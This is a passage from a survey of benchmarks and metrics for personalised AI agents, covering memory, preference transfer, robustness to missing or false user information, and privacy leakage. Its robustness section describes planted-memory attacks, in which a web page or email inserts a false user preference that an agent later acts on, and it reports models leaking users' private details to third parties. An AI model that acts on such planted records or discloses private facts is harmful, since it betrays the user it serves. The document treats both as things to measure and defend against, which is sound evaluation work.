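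*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, which tests personal and procedural memory together. Its test set follows 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each, in applications for travel, shopping, health, finance and other purposes. The agent's memory, including any mistakes, carries over between sessions, and later requests leave out details the user gave earlier. Of the 360 tasks in which the agent must act or produce a document, 303 require both kinds of memory.

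The agent completed 83.9% of the sessions that involved tools when the researchers supplied the correct memories, but 22.4% with the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so memory was the main obstacle. The researchers' own memory system reached 37.9%. They had trained it on different users from the same benchmark, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark's format.

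They also built a system that stores personal facts and procedures separately and combines them only when a task begins. Its completion score, which gives partial credit, was about 85% on tasks that needed only one kind of memory and 77.9% on tasks where a personal fact changed how the procedure applied, as with Maya's meetings.

The kinds of failure also shifted as histories grew. In failures from three memory systems, Qin and colleagues distinguished cases where a needed memory was missing from those where the agent failed to connect the right memories or retrieved a rival memory that didn't apply. The second kind rose from 59.8% of all failures in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones. A larger share doesn't by itself show that these failures became more frequent, but it does suggest that a test of simple recall would miss most of what goes wrong in a long relationship with a user.

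### Speed of recovery and damage to earlier tasks

Qian and colleagues propose separate metrics for how quickly an agent recovers from a change and for how much the change breaks. Adaptation latency counts requests:

α_L = min{r : z_r = z_{r+1} = … = z_{r+m−1} = 1}

Here z_r is 1 if the agent handles the r-th relevant request after the change correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. m is the number of successes in a row that count as recovery, and the latency is the position where the first such run begins. In an invented example, Maya's agent gets the results 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 on six meeting requests after she changes her mind. If one success is enough, the latency is 2. If recovery requires two in a row, it is 4, because a failure followed the success on the second request. A latency figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports m. If the agent doesn't recover within the test's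 T requests, the evaluator records T + 1 or infinity.

The user-conditioned regression rate covers tasks that the agent could already do for this user:

ρ = (tasks solved before the change and failed after it) / (tasks solved before the change)

If Maya's agent solved 20 of her tasks before the change and fails 3 of them afterwards (again, invented numbers), the rate is 3/20 = 0.15. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.38, which is why Qian and colleagues want intervals reported for small task sets. The rate also doesn't count tasks the agent newly learns, so it can be high even when the agent has improved overall.

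Both metrics depend on what the agent has already stored. Qian and colleagues illustrate this by simulating their example of the changed statistics tool for a light user, who has no saved skills that rely on the tool, and a power user, who has two. An agent that repairs its requests only after an error had a latency of 3 for both users, and it broke none of the light user's earlier tasks but half of the power user's. An agent that checks the tool's version number had a latency of 1 for both, with a regression rate of 0 for the light user and 0.17 for the power user.

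The success probabilities for these simulated agents are assumed, so the figures show how the metrics behave and are not evidence about real products. But they support the argument that evaluators should replay the same change on users with different stored histories. If nine light users and one power user took the test with the error-repairing agent, the average regression rate would be 0.05, which would barely reflect the power user's regressions. If each user went through a different change, evaluators couldn't tell whether the history or the change had caused the difference in results.

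From this argument Qian and colleagues derive four conditions for a test:

- A definite change happens at a known point.
- The agent's stored state persists across the change.
- The test measures effects on a part of the agent other than the one that changed, for instance on saved skills after a change to a tool.
- The test covers users with different stored states.

They checked 15 public test protocols, and none met all four conditions. Three, including MemoryAgentBench, met the first two, but none met either of the others. They stress that the finding is narrow. They selected the 15 from a list of 24 benchmarks and systems for tool use, memory, skills, safety and reliability, and the list did not include PersonaMem, PrefDisco or ETAPP, a test of personalised tool use. PraxisMemBench comes closer to the proposal because a changed preference can alter how a procedure applies. But each of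 its users goes through a separate series of events, so it doesn't replay the same change on different histories.

### Questions, guesses and unrequested help

Xu and colleagues list *PrefDisco* as the benchmark for interaction efficiency. The models tested in *PrefDisco* were very efficient if judged only by how few questions they asked, but they asked too few to find out what users wanted. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions in the *PrefDisco* study, performance levelled off at around three to five turns.

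A useful efficiency metric has to distinguish necessary questions from needless ones. Ning and colleagues do this with 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events from the life of one fictional user and can put questions to a simulated version of that user. The designers made sure that each missing detail is either recoverable from the log or known only to the user. They then compute two scores:

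recall = user-only details obtained by asking / all user-only details

precision = user-only details obtained by asking / all requests for information

Suppose Maya's agent needs the date and the budget for her dinner, and neither is on record. It asks for the date and for her diet, but her diet is already on record. Its recall is 1/2 because it never learned the budget, and its precision is 1/2 because one of its two questions was unnecessary.

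Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the tasks. Its recall was 44.2% and its precision 65.8%. The other models had recall between 10.6% and 25.7%, so they did not ask most of the necessary questions. They sometimes guessed correctly instead. Kimi K3, for example, obtained 15.9% of the user-only details by asking, yet met 39.3% of the marking criteria that depended on such details. The two figures use different averages, but the gap is large, so measuring task success alone can miss reckless guessing.

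Adding an explicit clarification phase raised recall and task success but lowered precision, as the agents asked more wrong questions along with more right ones. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an agent that weighs the burden each question places on the user. When the agent did not weigh this burden, it asked 1.79 times as many questions for a small gain in task utility.

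How many questions an agent should ask depends on how serious a wrong guess would be. A bad guess about background music is easy to correct, while a restaurant booking for twelve on the wrong evening may be expensive. If the agent stores Maya's answer about her usual budget, one question today can also save several next month. A test that covers only a single task counts the question against the agent but doesn't measure this later saving.

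A proactive agent offers help that the user didn't request. *Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures proactivity with a benchmark called ETAPP. The benchmark combines 50 instructions with 16 user profiles to make 800 cases, and gives the agent 33 functions for calendars, email, health data and similar purposes. In one example, when a user asks what to eat, a proactive agent also checks the user's recent workouts and health before answering. An LLM judge scores proactivity from 0 to 5 using key points that people wrote for each instruction.

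OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest proactivity score, 1.87, on a subset of 100 cases. It scored 3.69 for personalisation. Scores rose when the researchers had models write down what the user might need before using any tools, so part of the shortfall came from acting too soon on the literal request. These models are now about two years old, but *PersonaMem-v3* still lists the timing of proactive help as a hard problem for newer ones.

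A low proactivity score isn't always a fault. ETAPP rewards steps beyond the request that match the key points of annotators, who were not the users. Some people who ask for a lunch suggestion would welcome a check of their health data, while others would find it intrusive. Xu and colleagues say proactive help should be timely and avoid needless interruption. Measuring this would also require counting the suggestions that users reject or ignore.

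### Carrying a preference into a new task

PersonaMem measures out-of-domain performance with questions about new kinds of task. The best model scored 54% on these questions, compared with the average of 36%. Giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a search system for past messages helped more with these questions than with most other kinds, so part of the difficulty was finding the relevant remark. In *iPrefBench*, 26.9% of the tasks require the agent to use a preference from one app in another.

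Whether a transfer is correct is often a matter of opinion. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule and later mentions having no time to cook. The model reply suggests weekly scheduled lunchbox deliveries, since the user seems to love routine. That may be perceptive, or it may be an unjustified leap from exercise to food, since many people who like a regular class want variety at lunch. A benchmark that treats this reply as correct rewards behaviour that another evaluator might mark as over-personalisation.

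The same person can want different answers to the same question in different settings. Li and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants precise technical terms when she asks a medical question while studying for an exam, but plain language when she asks it during a medical emergency of her own. Applying her preference for technical detail in the emergency would be harmful, so the agent needs to store the setting along with the preference.

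Evaluators therefore need to test both whether an agent transfers preferences and whether it leaves them out where they don't apply. *MemCalib* (2026) examines whether models use each remembered item only where it applies, in health, coding and general assistance. For Maya, an evaluator could pair two requests: a private summary of a report, where her preference for short replies should apply, and the dinner invitation, where her colleagues need the full details. An agent that shortens both applies the preference too widely, while one that shortens neither fails to transfer it. A test with only the summary would miss the first error.

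## Robustness: correct answers from missing, irrelevant, false or planted user information

An agent may know exactly when a preference applies and still get Maya's dinner wrong because its information about her is faulty. The right response depends on the fault:

| Fault | Example for Maya | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | She gives no date for the dinner | Check her records, then ask her or say that the date is unknown |
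| Irrelevant | The agent knows which skin cream she buys | Ignore it |
| False | She says a steakhouse is fully vegetarian | Correct her, then help with the dinner she wants |
| Planted | A web page has added a note to memory that she always books the most expensive room | Refuse to rely on the note, and check with her if it matters |

The agent often can't tell which fault it faces. A note that Maya eats meat could come from her own mistake, a guess by the agent or an attacker.

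### Missing information

A detail may be missing from the request but present in the user's profile, or missing from both. Xu and colleagues list the benchmarks PTBench and ConvoMem under "accuracy under ambiguity", and each covers one of these cases.

*Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PTBench, a benchmark built from requests such as "Order me a hamburger from KFC", which leaves out the delivery address and the time. The agent has to find these details in the user's profile and pass them to the right tool. The 1,083 requests come from 80 invented users and concern shopping, takeaway food, entertainment, work and travel. Every model was less accurate with details from the profile than with details from the request. GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored 68.3% on profile details and 81.2% on request details.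 It got everything right in only 18.5% of cases, partly because it also had to choose which of three services the user would prefer, and it chose correctly 54.8% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also trained a small model on similar requests. With full profiles, it got everything right in about 27% of cases, for users in its training data and for new ones. When they removed basic attributes such as location from the profiles in training and testing, accuracy fell to 9.7% for new users but only to 24.3% for users in the training data. The model had probably learned those users' details from the training answers. A test limited to them would therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy caused by missing information.

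PTBench's instructions forbid the model from asking the user questions, so an agent that would have asked where to send a hamburger gets no credit for that caution.

*Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) includes questions about details the user never gave. For 14,910 of its 75,336 questions, the correct answer is "I don't know". For example, the user says that John works in marketing and joined last March, then asks for John's phone number. In a harder version, the user says the team is considering three suppliers and later asks which one it chose.

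Pakhomov and colleagues discuss accuracy in other categories but give no figure for these questions. Such a figure would mean little by itself, because a system that always replied "I don't know" would get all 14,910 right and score 19.8% on the whole benchmark. A memory system may also score higher on these questions because it loses facts. With short histories, Mem0 recalled 77.5% of the facts users had shared, against 94.7% for a model that read every conversation. Evaluators should therefore report both how often the agent invents an answer to an unanswerable question and how often it declines to answer an answerable one.

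Newer models still rarely detect that a request is incomplete. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 4,623 requests for films, books, news, products or local businesses. Each request had one deliberate fault, and the models could see part of the user's history and some facts about the available items. On average, they detected 51.5% of all faults, but only 10.0% when the fault was a lack of necessary information.

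That 10.0% may overstate the problem. Some requests count as incomplete because several items would satisfy them, and a user who asks for a comedy may prefer three suggestions to a question.

### Relevant and irrelevant preferences

Even accurate information about a user can make an answer wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust model as one that answers correctly whether or not the user's preferences are relevant, and follows them when they are.

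Their framework, PERG, applies this definition to 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three existing tests: MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA. Relevant preferences, such as "I prefer practical examples", concern how to explain an answer and shouldn't change which option is right. Irrelevant ones include a taste for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats.

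Let A₀ be the set of questions a model answers correctly without preferences, and A₁ the set it answers correctly with them. PERG has four metrics, all better when lower:

- Breakage rate is the share of A₀ that the model gets wrong once it has the preference.
- Alignment failure is the share of A₀ for which the reply doesn't follow the preference.
- Robustness error is the share of A₀ with either fault.
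- Performance variation is 1 − |A₀ ∩ A₁| / |A₀ ∪ A₁|, which counts answers gained as well as answers lost.

In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without preferences and 78 with them. It lost 6 correct answers and gained 4 others, so the net drop of 2 points understates the losses. Its breakage rate is 6/80, or 7.5%. It answered 74 questions correctly both times and 84 at least once, so its performance variation is 1 − 74/84, or 11.9%. Suppose it also ignored the preference in 8 of the 80 questions it had answered correctly without preferences, and 2 of those 8 were among the 6 it lost. Alignment failure is then 8/80, or 10%, and robustness error is (6 + 8 − 2)/80, or 15%.

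Okite and colleagues tested fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results with one relevant preference, in per cent:

| Model | Breakage rate | Alignment failure | Robustness error | Performance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 7.2 | 20.5 | 26.3 |
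| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 | 19.5 | 34.6 | 45.9 |

Larger models generally did better. Training on preferences didn't reliably help. Janus, a version of Mistral-7B trained on many different user preferences, followed preferences less often than Mistral did.

Like the regression rate, the breakage rate counts only correct answers that become wrong. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode had a breakage rate of 10.6% but a performance variation of 29.6%. These figures imply that for every 100 questions it originally answered correctly, it lost about 11 correct answers and gained about 27. Adding a preference made this model more accurate overall, but users whose correct answers became wrong were still worse off.

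Adding five irrelevant preferences made 5.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers wrong, almost the same as the 5.6% for one relevant preference. For Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral-7B, the figures were 17.8% and 17.3%. This fits the possibility, already raised by the *PrefDisco* results, that adding any extra instructions causes many of these errors.

When the relevant preference was listed among the five irrelevant ones, personalisation suffered most. Llama's breakage rate rose only to 6.9%, but its alignment failure rose from 4.4% to 15.9%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 12.4% to 34.1%. Similarly, a long profile could make Maya's agent overlook her diet even when the profile includes it. Clutter also affects how well models notice faulty requests. When Chen and colleagues removed unnecessary fields from 400 cases, the models' combined score for noticing, diagnosing and handling faults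 rose by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How a preference breaks an answer

A language model uses the steps it has written as input for the next ones, so a user's preference for brevity can remove steps that the model needs. Suppose Maya asks how to split a bill of £480 plus 10% service among twelve diners, two of whom are guests and don't pay. A model that writes out its working calculates the total of £528, counts ten payers and gets £52.80 each. If it goes straight to a one-line answer, it has to do all of this at once and may divide by twelve, which gives £44.

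Okite and colleagues offer this explanation for questions that need complex reasoning, but their results support it only partly. Telling Mistral-7B to think step by step cut its breakage rate from 26.3% to 17.6%, as the explanation predicts, but the same instruction left the small Llama model's rate at about 17%. On TruthfulQA, preferences for clarity and concision did the least damage, while preferences for context or practical examples did more. One model correctly answered that a cat can die only once, but chose "A cat has nine lives" when the user preferred context and background. The researchers suspect that such preferences make models overthink. On MMLU they found no consistent pattern.

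Brevity is therefore a plausible danger in calculations and other multi-step questions, but it may be the safer style for short factual questions. An evaluator who tests only one kind of question could reach the wrong conclusion about brevity.

Some of the breakage may come from replies in which the scoring program couldn't find an answer, rather than from factual errors. With a preference in the prompt, eight of twelve models became over 40% more likely to give such a reply. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a more troubling mechanism, in which information about the user biases the model towards a false answer that suits that user. PERG can't detect much of this because its preferences concern style and don't favour any particular answer.

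### Mistaken users

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems*, test misinformed users with a benchmark called RecBench+. It contains 34,494 requests for films and books, of which 7,155 include a false claim. In one example, a user likes "Avatar", believes that Steven Spielberg directed it, and asks for similar films by him. (James Cameron directed it.) The condition match rate is the percentage of recommended items that meet the request's conditions. When the models had to recommend five films, it fell steeply:

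| Request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the condition directly | 65.7 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| Describes it indirectly | 26.6 | 27.7 | 19.5 |
| Contains a false claim | 7.7 | 10.5 | 6.2 |

Models could notice the errors and still get these low scores. A user who thinks Spielberg made "Avatar" might want Spielberg's films or James Cameron's. RecBench+ accepts only films by the person the user named, so an agent that corrects the mistake and recommends Cameron's other films gets no credit.

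The training results also suggest that the answer key is part of the problem. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on requests like the benchmark's. On requests with directly stated conditions, the trained model found 41.0% of the correct films, close to GPT-4o's 43.6% in the five-film test. On requests with false claims, it found 30.7%, against 5.2% for GPT-4o. The small model is unlikely to know more about directors than GPT-4o, so it more likely learned which half of a contradictory request is scored as correct.

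RecBench+ also records how often a model recommends nothing, and counts this as a good sign when the request contains a false claim. But a model can recommend nothing for many reasons, and doing so leaves the user without the film recommendation they wanted.

Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by scoring the parts of a good response separately. Three LLM judges decide whether the reply notices the fault, how precisely it identifies the cause, and how well it repairs the request, asks for clarification or refuses. The combined score is

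capability = D × 2LS / (L + S)

where D is the share of faults noticed, and L and S are the average scores for diagnosis and handling in the cases where the model noticed the fault. GPT-5.5 had D = 0.596, L = 0.917 and S = 0.826, which gives 0.518. Its main weakness is therefore noticing the fault, since it usually responds well once it has done so. The models on average noticed 62.9% of requests that contradicted themselves or the available evidence, far more than the 10.0% for incomplete requests.

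When the contradiction is between a request and the user's own history, an agent should be slower to correct the user. If Maya says a steakhouse is vegetarian, the agent can check the menu. If she says she likes hybrid meetings but her old messages contradict this, she is the better authority and has probably changed her mind.

### Planted memories

A planted memory is a false record that someone other than the user has inserted into the agent's memory, for instance through a web page, email or shared document the agent read. It can do more lasting harm than a false statement in a single conversation, because the agent may retrieve it weeks later and treat it as something the user said.

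An agent can protect itself by recording where each memory came from. It can then treat a restaurant's web page as evidence about the restaurant, but not about Maya's preferences. If the source is unclear and the action is costly or hard to undo, it should ask her.

Evaluators need to measure resistance to planted information both when the agent stores it and when the agent acts on it. In a hypothetical test, an agent stores 30 of 100 planted statements, and 12 of those 30 later change what it does. The storage rate is 30%, the overall success rate of the attack is 12%, and 40% of the stored statements had an effect. An agent that stores many planted statements but acts on none of them in the test is safer than its storage rate suggests, though a different request might still trigger one.

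The evaluator also needs to run the same tasks with a clean memory, because Maya's agent might have booked the expensive room even without the planted note. The test should cover several sessions, since the harm may appear long after the agent stores the note. It should also include genuine changes of preference, because an agent that never updates its memory would resist every attack but miss those changes.

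### What robustness costs

An agent that checks more often will interrupt more often. The models tested in RPCBench rarely do so needlessly, with false alarms in only 0.55% of cases on 400 requests without faults. But even a small rise in false alarms could matter if most requests are sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests lack necessary information, and that a new version of an agent notices 50% of these instead of 10%, while its false alarms rise from 0.55% to 5% (the new rates and the mix of requests are invented). The new version catches 20 more incomplete requests but needlessly interrupts about 42 more sound ones. The extra interruptions are worth it for bank transfers but not for film suggestions. Chen and colleagues warn that their benchmark doesn't estimate how common such faults are in real use, so a developer would have to measure this separately.

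Caution about false or planted memories can also delay an agent's response to real changes. If Maya's agent waits for a second piece of evidence before replacing her preference for online meetings, it will get at least one more invitation wrong after she has told it about the change. This delay is avoidable when she states the change directly. In ConvoMem, a system that read the whole history correctly answered 96–98% of questions about changed facts when the history was short, and 85–92% after 300 conversations. The agent could therefore accept Maya's direct statements at once and require confirmation only for changes it has inferred or read elsewhere. This rule would still delay its response when her behaviour changes and she doesn't mention it.

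Preventing user preferences from making answers less accurate can weaken personalisation. Okite and colleagues propose Pref-Aligner, a method in which a model first answers without seeing the preferences and then edits its answer to suit them. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to 1.1%, while alignment failure rose slightly, from 4.4% to 5.6%. For Qwen3-8B, breakage fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, but alignment failure rose much more, from 7.2% to 26.1%. As a result, Qwen3-8B's robustness error, PERG's combined measure, rose from 20.5% to 27.4%. For Mistral-7B, the breakage rate itself rose, from 26.3% to 30.9%.

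*When Personalization Misleads* reports a method that restores factual accuracy without harming personalisation, so the loss of personalisation may not be inevitable. However, editing at the end suits only preferences about presentation. Rewording a finished plan for dinner at a steakhouse can't make it suit Maya, because her diet should have guided the search for a restaurant from the start.

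## Privacy risk: leaking too much and withholding too much

An agent can harm Maya by telling the wrong person something about her, even if everything it knows is correct and up to date. Who should be told depends on the information. Her doctor needs to know about her anxiety medication before prescribing anything else, but her landlord has no claim to that information. The landlord may reasonably ask about her salary before she signs a lease, but her doctor normally has no use for it.

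These judgements follow from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. Under this theory, whether a disclosure violates privacy depends on who shares what kind of information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. A list of forbidden topics therefore can't protect Maya. An agent that never mentioned health would withhold information her doctor needs, and one that treated salary as harmless might tell her colleagues what she earns.

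*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) gives examples of improper information flows in messages that GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, drafted for invented users. One message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. Another, to emergency room staff about symptoms, mentioned that the user's employer was withholding a $3,500 bonus. Contextual integrity concerns what the recipient is entitled to know, so the disclosure to the landlord is improper even though the landlord might well want to know about the licence.

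### Two errors in one decision

For each stored fact and each recipient, the agent either shares the fact or withholds it. It can therefore make two kinds of error:

leakage rate = improper facts shared / all improper facts

over-secrecy rate = needed facts withheld / all needed facts

In an invented example, Maya's agent has ten facts about her and writes to a letting agency about a flat. The agency needs three of them, such as her income and moving date, and the other seven would be improper to share. The agent shares two of the seven, a leakage rate of 29%, and withholds one of the three, an over-secrecy rate of 33%. An agent that shared nothing (0% leakage, 100% over-secrecy) would be no use for renting a flat, and nor would one that shared everything (100% leakage, 0% over-secrecy).

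Some changes to an agent reduce one error but increase the other. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, compared ways of presenting memories to a model. They counted it as leakage when memories from one part of a user's life inappropriately affected an answer about another part, even if only the user read it. Supplying only memories that closely resembled the request cut average leakage from 56.2% to 24.4%, but raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 23.3% to 71.3%. In the best version of another method, which grouped memories under headings such as "health" and "finance", leakage fell by an average of 8.8 points and the failure rate also fell slightly, to 20.7%. The headings probably helped the models tell relevant memories from irrelevant ones, whereas the similarity filter mostly gave them less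 to use.

The use of preferences needs the same two measurements. *BenchPreS* tests how models use preferences in messages to third parties, and reports both how often a model applies a preference wrongly and how often it applies one appropriately. Models that followed preferences more strongly also applied them more often where they didn't belong.

A test that covers only outgoing messages would miss over-secrecy towards the user herself, as with Maya's question about the wine pairing.

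### What an assistant stores about real people

How much an agent can leak depends on what it has stored. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. The 80 participants, mostly from the United States and Europe, donated copies of their data, which they had obtained under European data protection law. Of these participants, 65 had memory entries, with an average of about 32 each.

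ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. The true share may be somewhat lower because the researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". The phrases they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, most often health. The memories of 35% of participants included health information. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks it to. 52% of the entries described a mental state, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure. Such an entry may reveal more than an address does, though most legal lists of sensitive data don't include it.

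GPT-4o did this labelling and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on mental states but only 74% of the time on the legal categories, so the 28% and 7% are rough figures. Most entries (77%) directly stated or paraphrased what users had written. Others went beyond the evidence. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. A wrong guess about someone's health can do as much harm as a true disclosure if an agent passes it on.

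ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. The study's entries came from a tool that saved individual notes during a chat, not from the background process described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* post. The percentages may be quite different for the current version.

### How small risks add up

A low leakage rate per task can add up to a high risk over months of use. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaking something in each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 40 tasks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

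Real tasks aren't independent. An agent that leaks only in messages to landlords will never leak for a user who owns her home, but may leak every week for one who is looking for a flat. Evaluators therefore need to measure directly how leaks accumulate, by following the same user through many tasks.

Mireshghallah and colleagues built the CIMemories benchmark for this purpose. It contains ten invented people with an average of 147 attributes each, such as an income or a diagnosis. The model receives all of a person's attributes as memories and writes messages for about 46 tasks, each with a named recipient. An LLM judge then lists the attributes that each message reveals. There are two scores:

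- Violation@n is the share of attributes that the model reveals at least once where it should have withheld them, when it attempts each task n times.
- Completeness is the share of needed attributes that a message includes, averaged over tasks. Subtracting it from 100% gives the over-secrecy rate.

These are the results for five attempts per task, in per cent:

| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
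|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o leaked least but left out more than half of what recipients needed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are on the Pareto front. Because Mistral-7B did badly on both leaking and withholding, much of the difference between models comes from how well they distinguish facts to share from facts to withhold, not only from how willing they are to share.

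With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. The starting figure corresponds to only about one leaked attribute across all ten people, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the total after 40 tasks is not negligible. With five attempts per task, the total after 40 tasks reached 25.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 9.6% chance of leaking each attribute, the total would have been about 40%. GPT-5 therefore leaked some attributes repeatedly, but an evaluator who ran each prompt only once would have missed most of the attributes it leaked over five attempts.

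The five-attempt figure may overstate what other people learn. If Maya asks for five drafts and sends one, the recipient sees only the leaks in that one. The figure is a better guide to the risk from an agent that sends messages without review.

The two scores also aren't directly comparable. An attribute counts as a violation if it leaks in even one of dozens of tasks, while completeness is an average. A model with 25% violations and 57% completeness doesn't leak a quarter of the improper facts in a typical message. Adding more tasks to the benchmark would probably raise every model's violation score and leave completeness roughly unchanged.

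Much of the data has no label for whether the model should share it. GPT-5 produced the labels by answering as three types of people, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it, ten times each. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only when all the answers agreed. On average, a task has 6.7 attributes that the model should share and 83.7 that it should withhold. The remaining 56 or so of the 147 attributes, or 38%, have no label and do not count towards the scores. Leaving out disputed cases is reasonable when people disagree about norms, but the benchmark therefore provides little information about the decisions on which an agent most needs guidance. Using GPT-5 for the labels may also have raised GPT-5's own scores.

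The judge counts an attribute as revealed only if the message states its whole value. A vague reference to "health problems" is not a violation, and a needed fact that the model paraphrases loosely may count as missing. Both scores are probably lower than with a more lenient judge.

The errors suggest that models can identify which area of life a task concerns but not which details belong in the message. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter privacy instructions reduced its leaks but also made its messages less complete. Letting a Qwen model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

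*Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses the benchmark to measure how fine-tuning a model for helpfulness affects this judgement. Hannoon and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments because its memories depend heavily on one another.

### Conversations or attributes

The same behaviour can produce very different leakage rates, depending on what the evaluator counts. In an invented example, Maya's agent has 100 conversations with other people on her behalf, and the same seven facts are improper to share in all of them. The agent reveals two of the facts in each of ten conversations, and across those ten it reveals six of the seven at least once.

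| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a leak | 10/100 | 10% |
| Chances to leak a fact | 20/700 | 2.9% |
| Facts that ever leaked | 6/7 | 86% |

PrivacyBench, the benchmark by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, counts conversations, so it would report 10%. CIMemories counts attributes and would report 86%. Counting conversations treats a conversation that reveals one secret the same as one that reveals five. Counting attributes shows how much of the user's private information has leaked, but not how often leaks occur. Neither method gives a diagnosis more weight than a minor detail, so an evaluator would need to report the most harmful leaks separately.

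Agents that act on websites can leak information without writing a message. If Maya's agent types her diagnosis into the comment box of a restaurant's booking form, the restaurant learns it even though the agent's report to Maya doesn't mention it. AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, tests web agents for data minimisation, or using only the private information a task requires. According to Mireshghallah and colleagues, the benchmark follows agents through realistic, multi-step tasks and has demonstrated leaks along the way. An evaluator who read only the agent's final answer could miss these leaks.

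### Leaks that no single disclosure reveals

Records that are harmless by themselves may reveal a sensitive fact when combined. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the booking code, and in a third comes across a directory entry showing that the code refers to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three records reveal where and when the user goes for counselling. An agent might then mention the counselling in a packing list for the appointment, although the task doesn't require it.

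Their benchmark, MemJoin, contains 288 invented cases of this kind. In each, the full history supports the sensitive conclusion but no single session does. Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, then passed up to five records to the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which carried out an ordinary task. A case counts as a disclosure if at least two of three answers link the right person to the service, the place and the date. An answer that reveals only that someone attends counselling doesn't count, so the rates leave out many partial leaks.

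The six systems had disclosure rates of 5.9% to 13.9%, compared with 22.9% when the model read the full history. Their rates were lower partly because they forgot information. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, passed on all three details in only 60.2% of trials. When the model received everything each system had stored, the rate rose for all six. Improving an agent's recall may therefore increase leakage even if the way it handles private information stays the same.

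Memory systems can also make the connection easier. A-Mem, which stores memories as linked notes, had the highest disclosure rate and led to disclosures in 40 cases. In 15 of those cases, the model had not disclosed the information when it read the full history.

To test whether these connections matter, Yang and colleagues took the names and identifiers that linked records and replaced them with labels that differed from clause to clause. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A filter that only looks for sensitive words would have found the same words before and after the change.

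Several defences reduced disclosure, but some also reduced task completion. With A-Mem, masking personal details eliminated disclosure but cut the share of completed tasks from 20.2% to 5.2%. Instructing the model to protect privacy barely changed its disclosure rate (from 13.9% to 13.2%). A second model that checked each answer and deleted improper details before release did best. Disclosure fell to zero and task completion rose to 27.8%, partly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer omitted unrelated personal information. But this second model received information about what each task permitted, which a real agent would have to work out.

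MemJoin is a weaker test of how much privacy defences reduce an agent's usefulness, because memory helped little on its tasks to begin with. The model completed 12.8% of the tasks with no history and 13.5% to 20.1% with the six memory systems.

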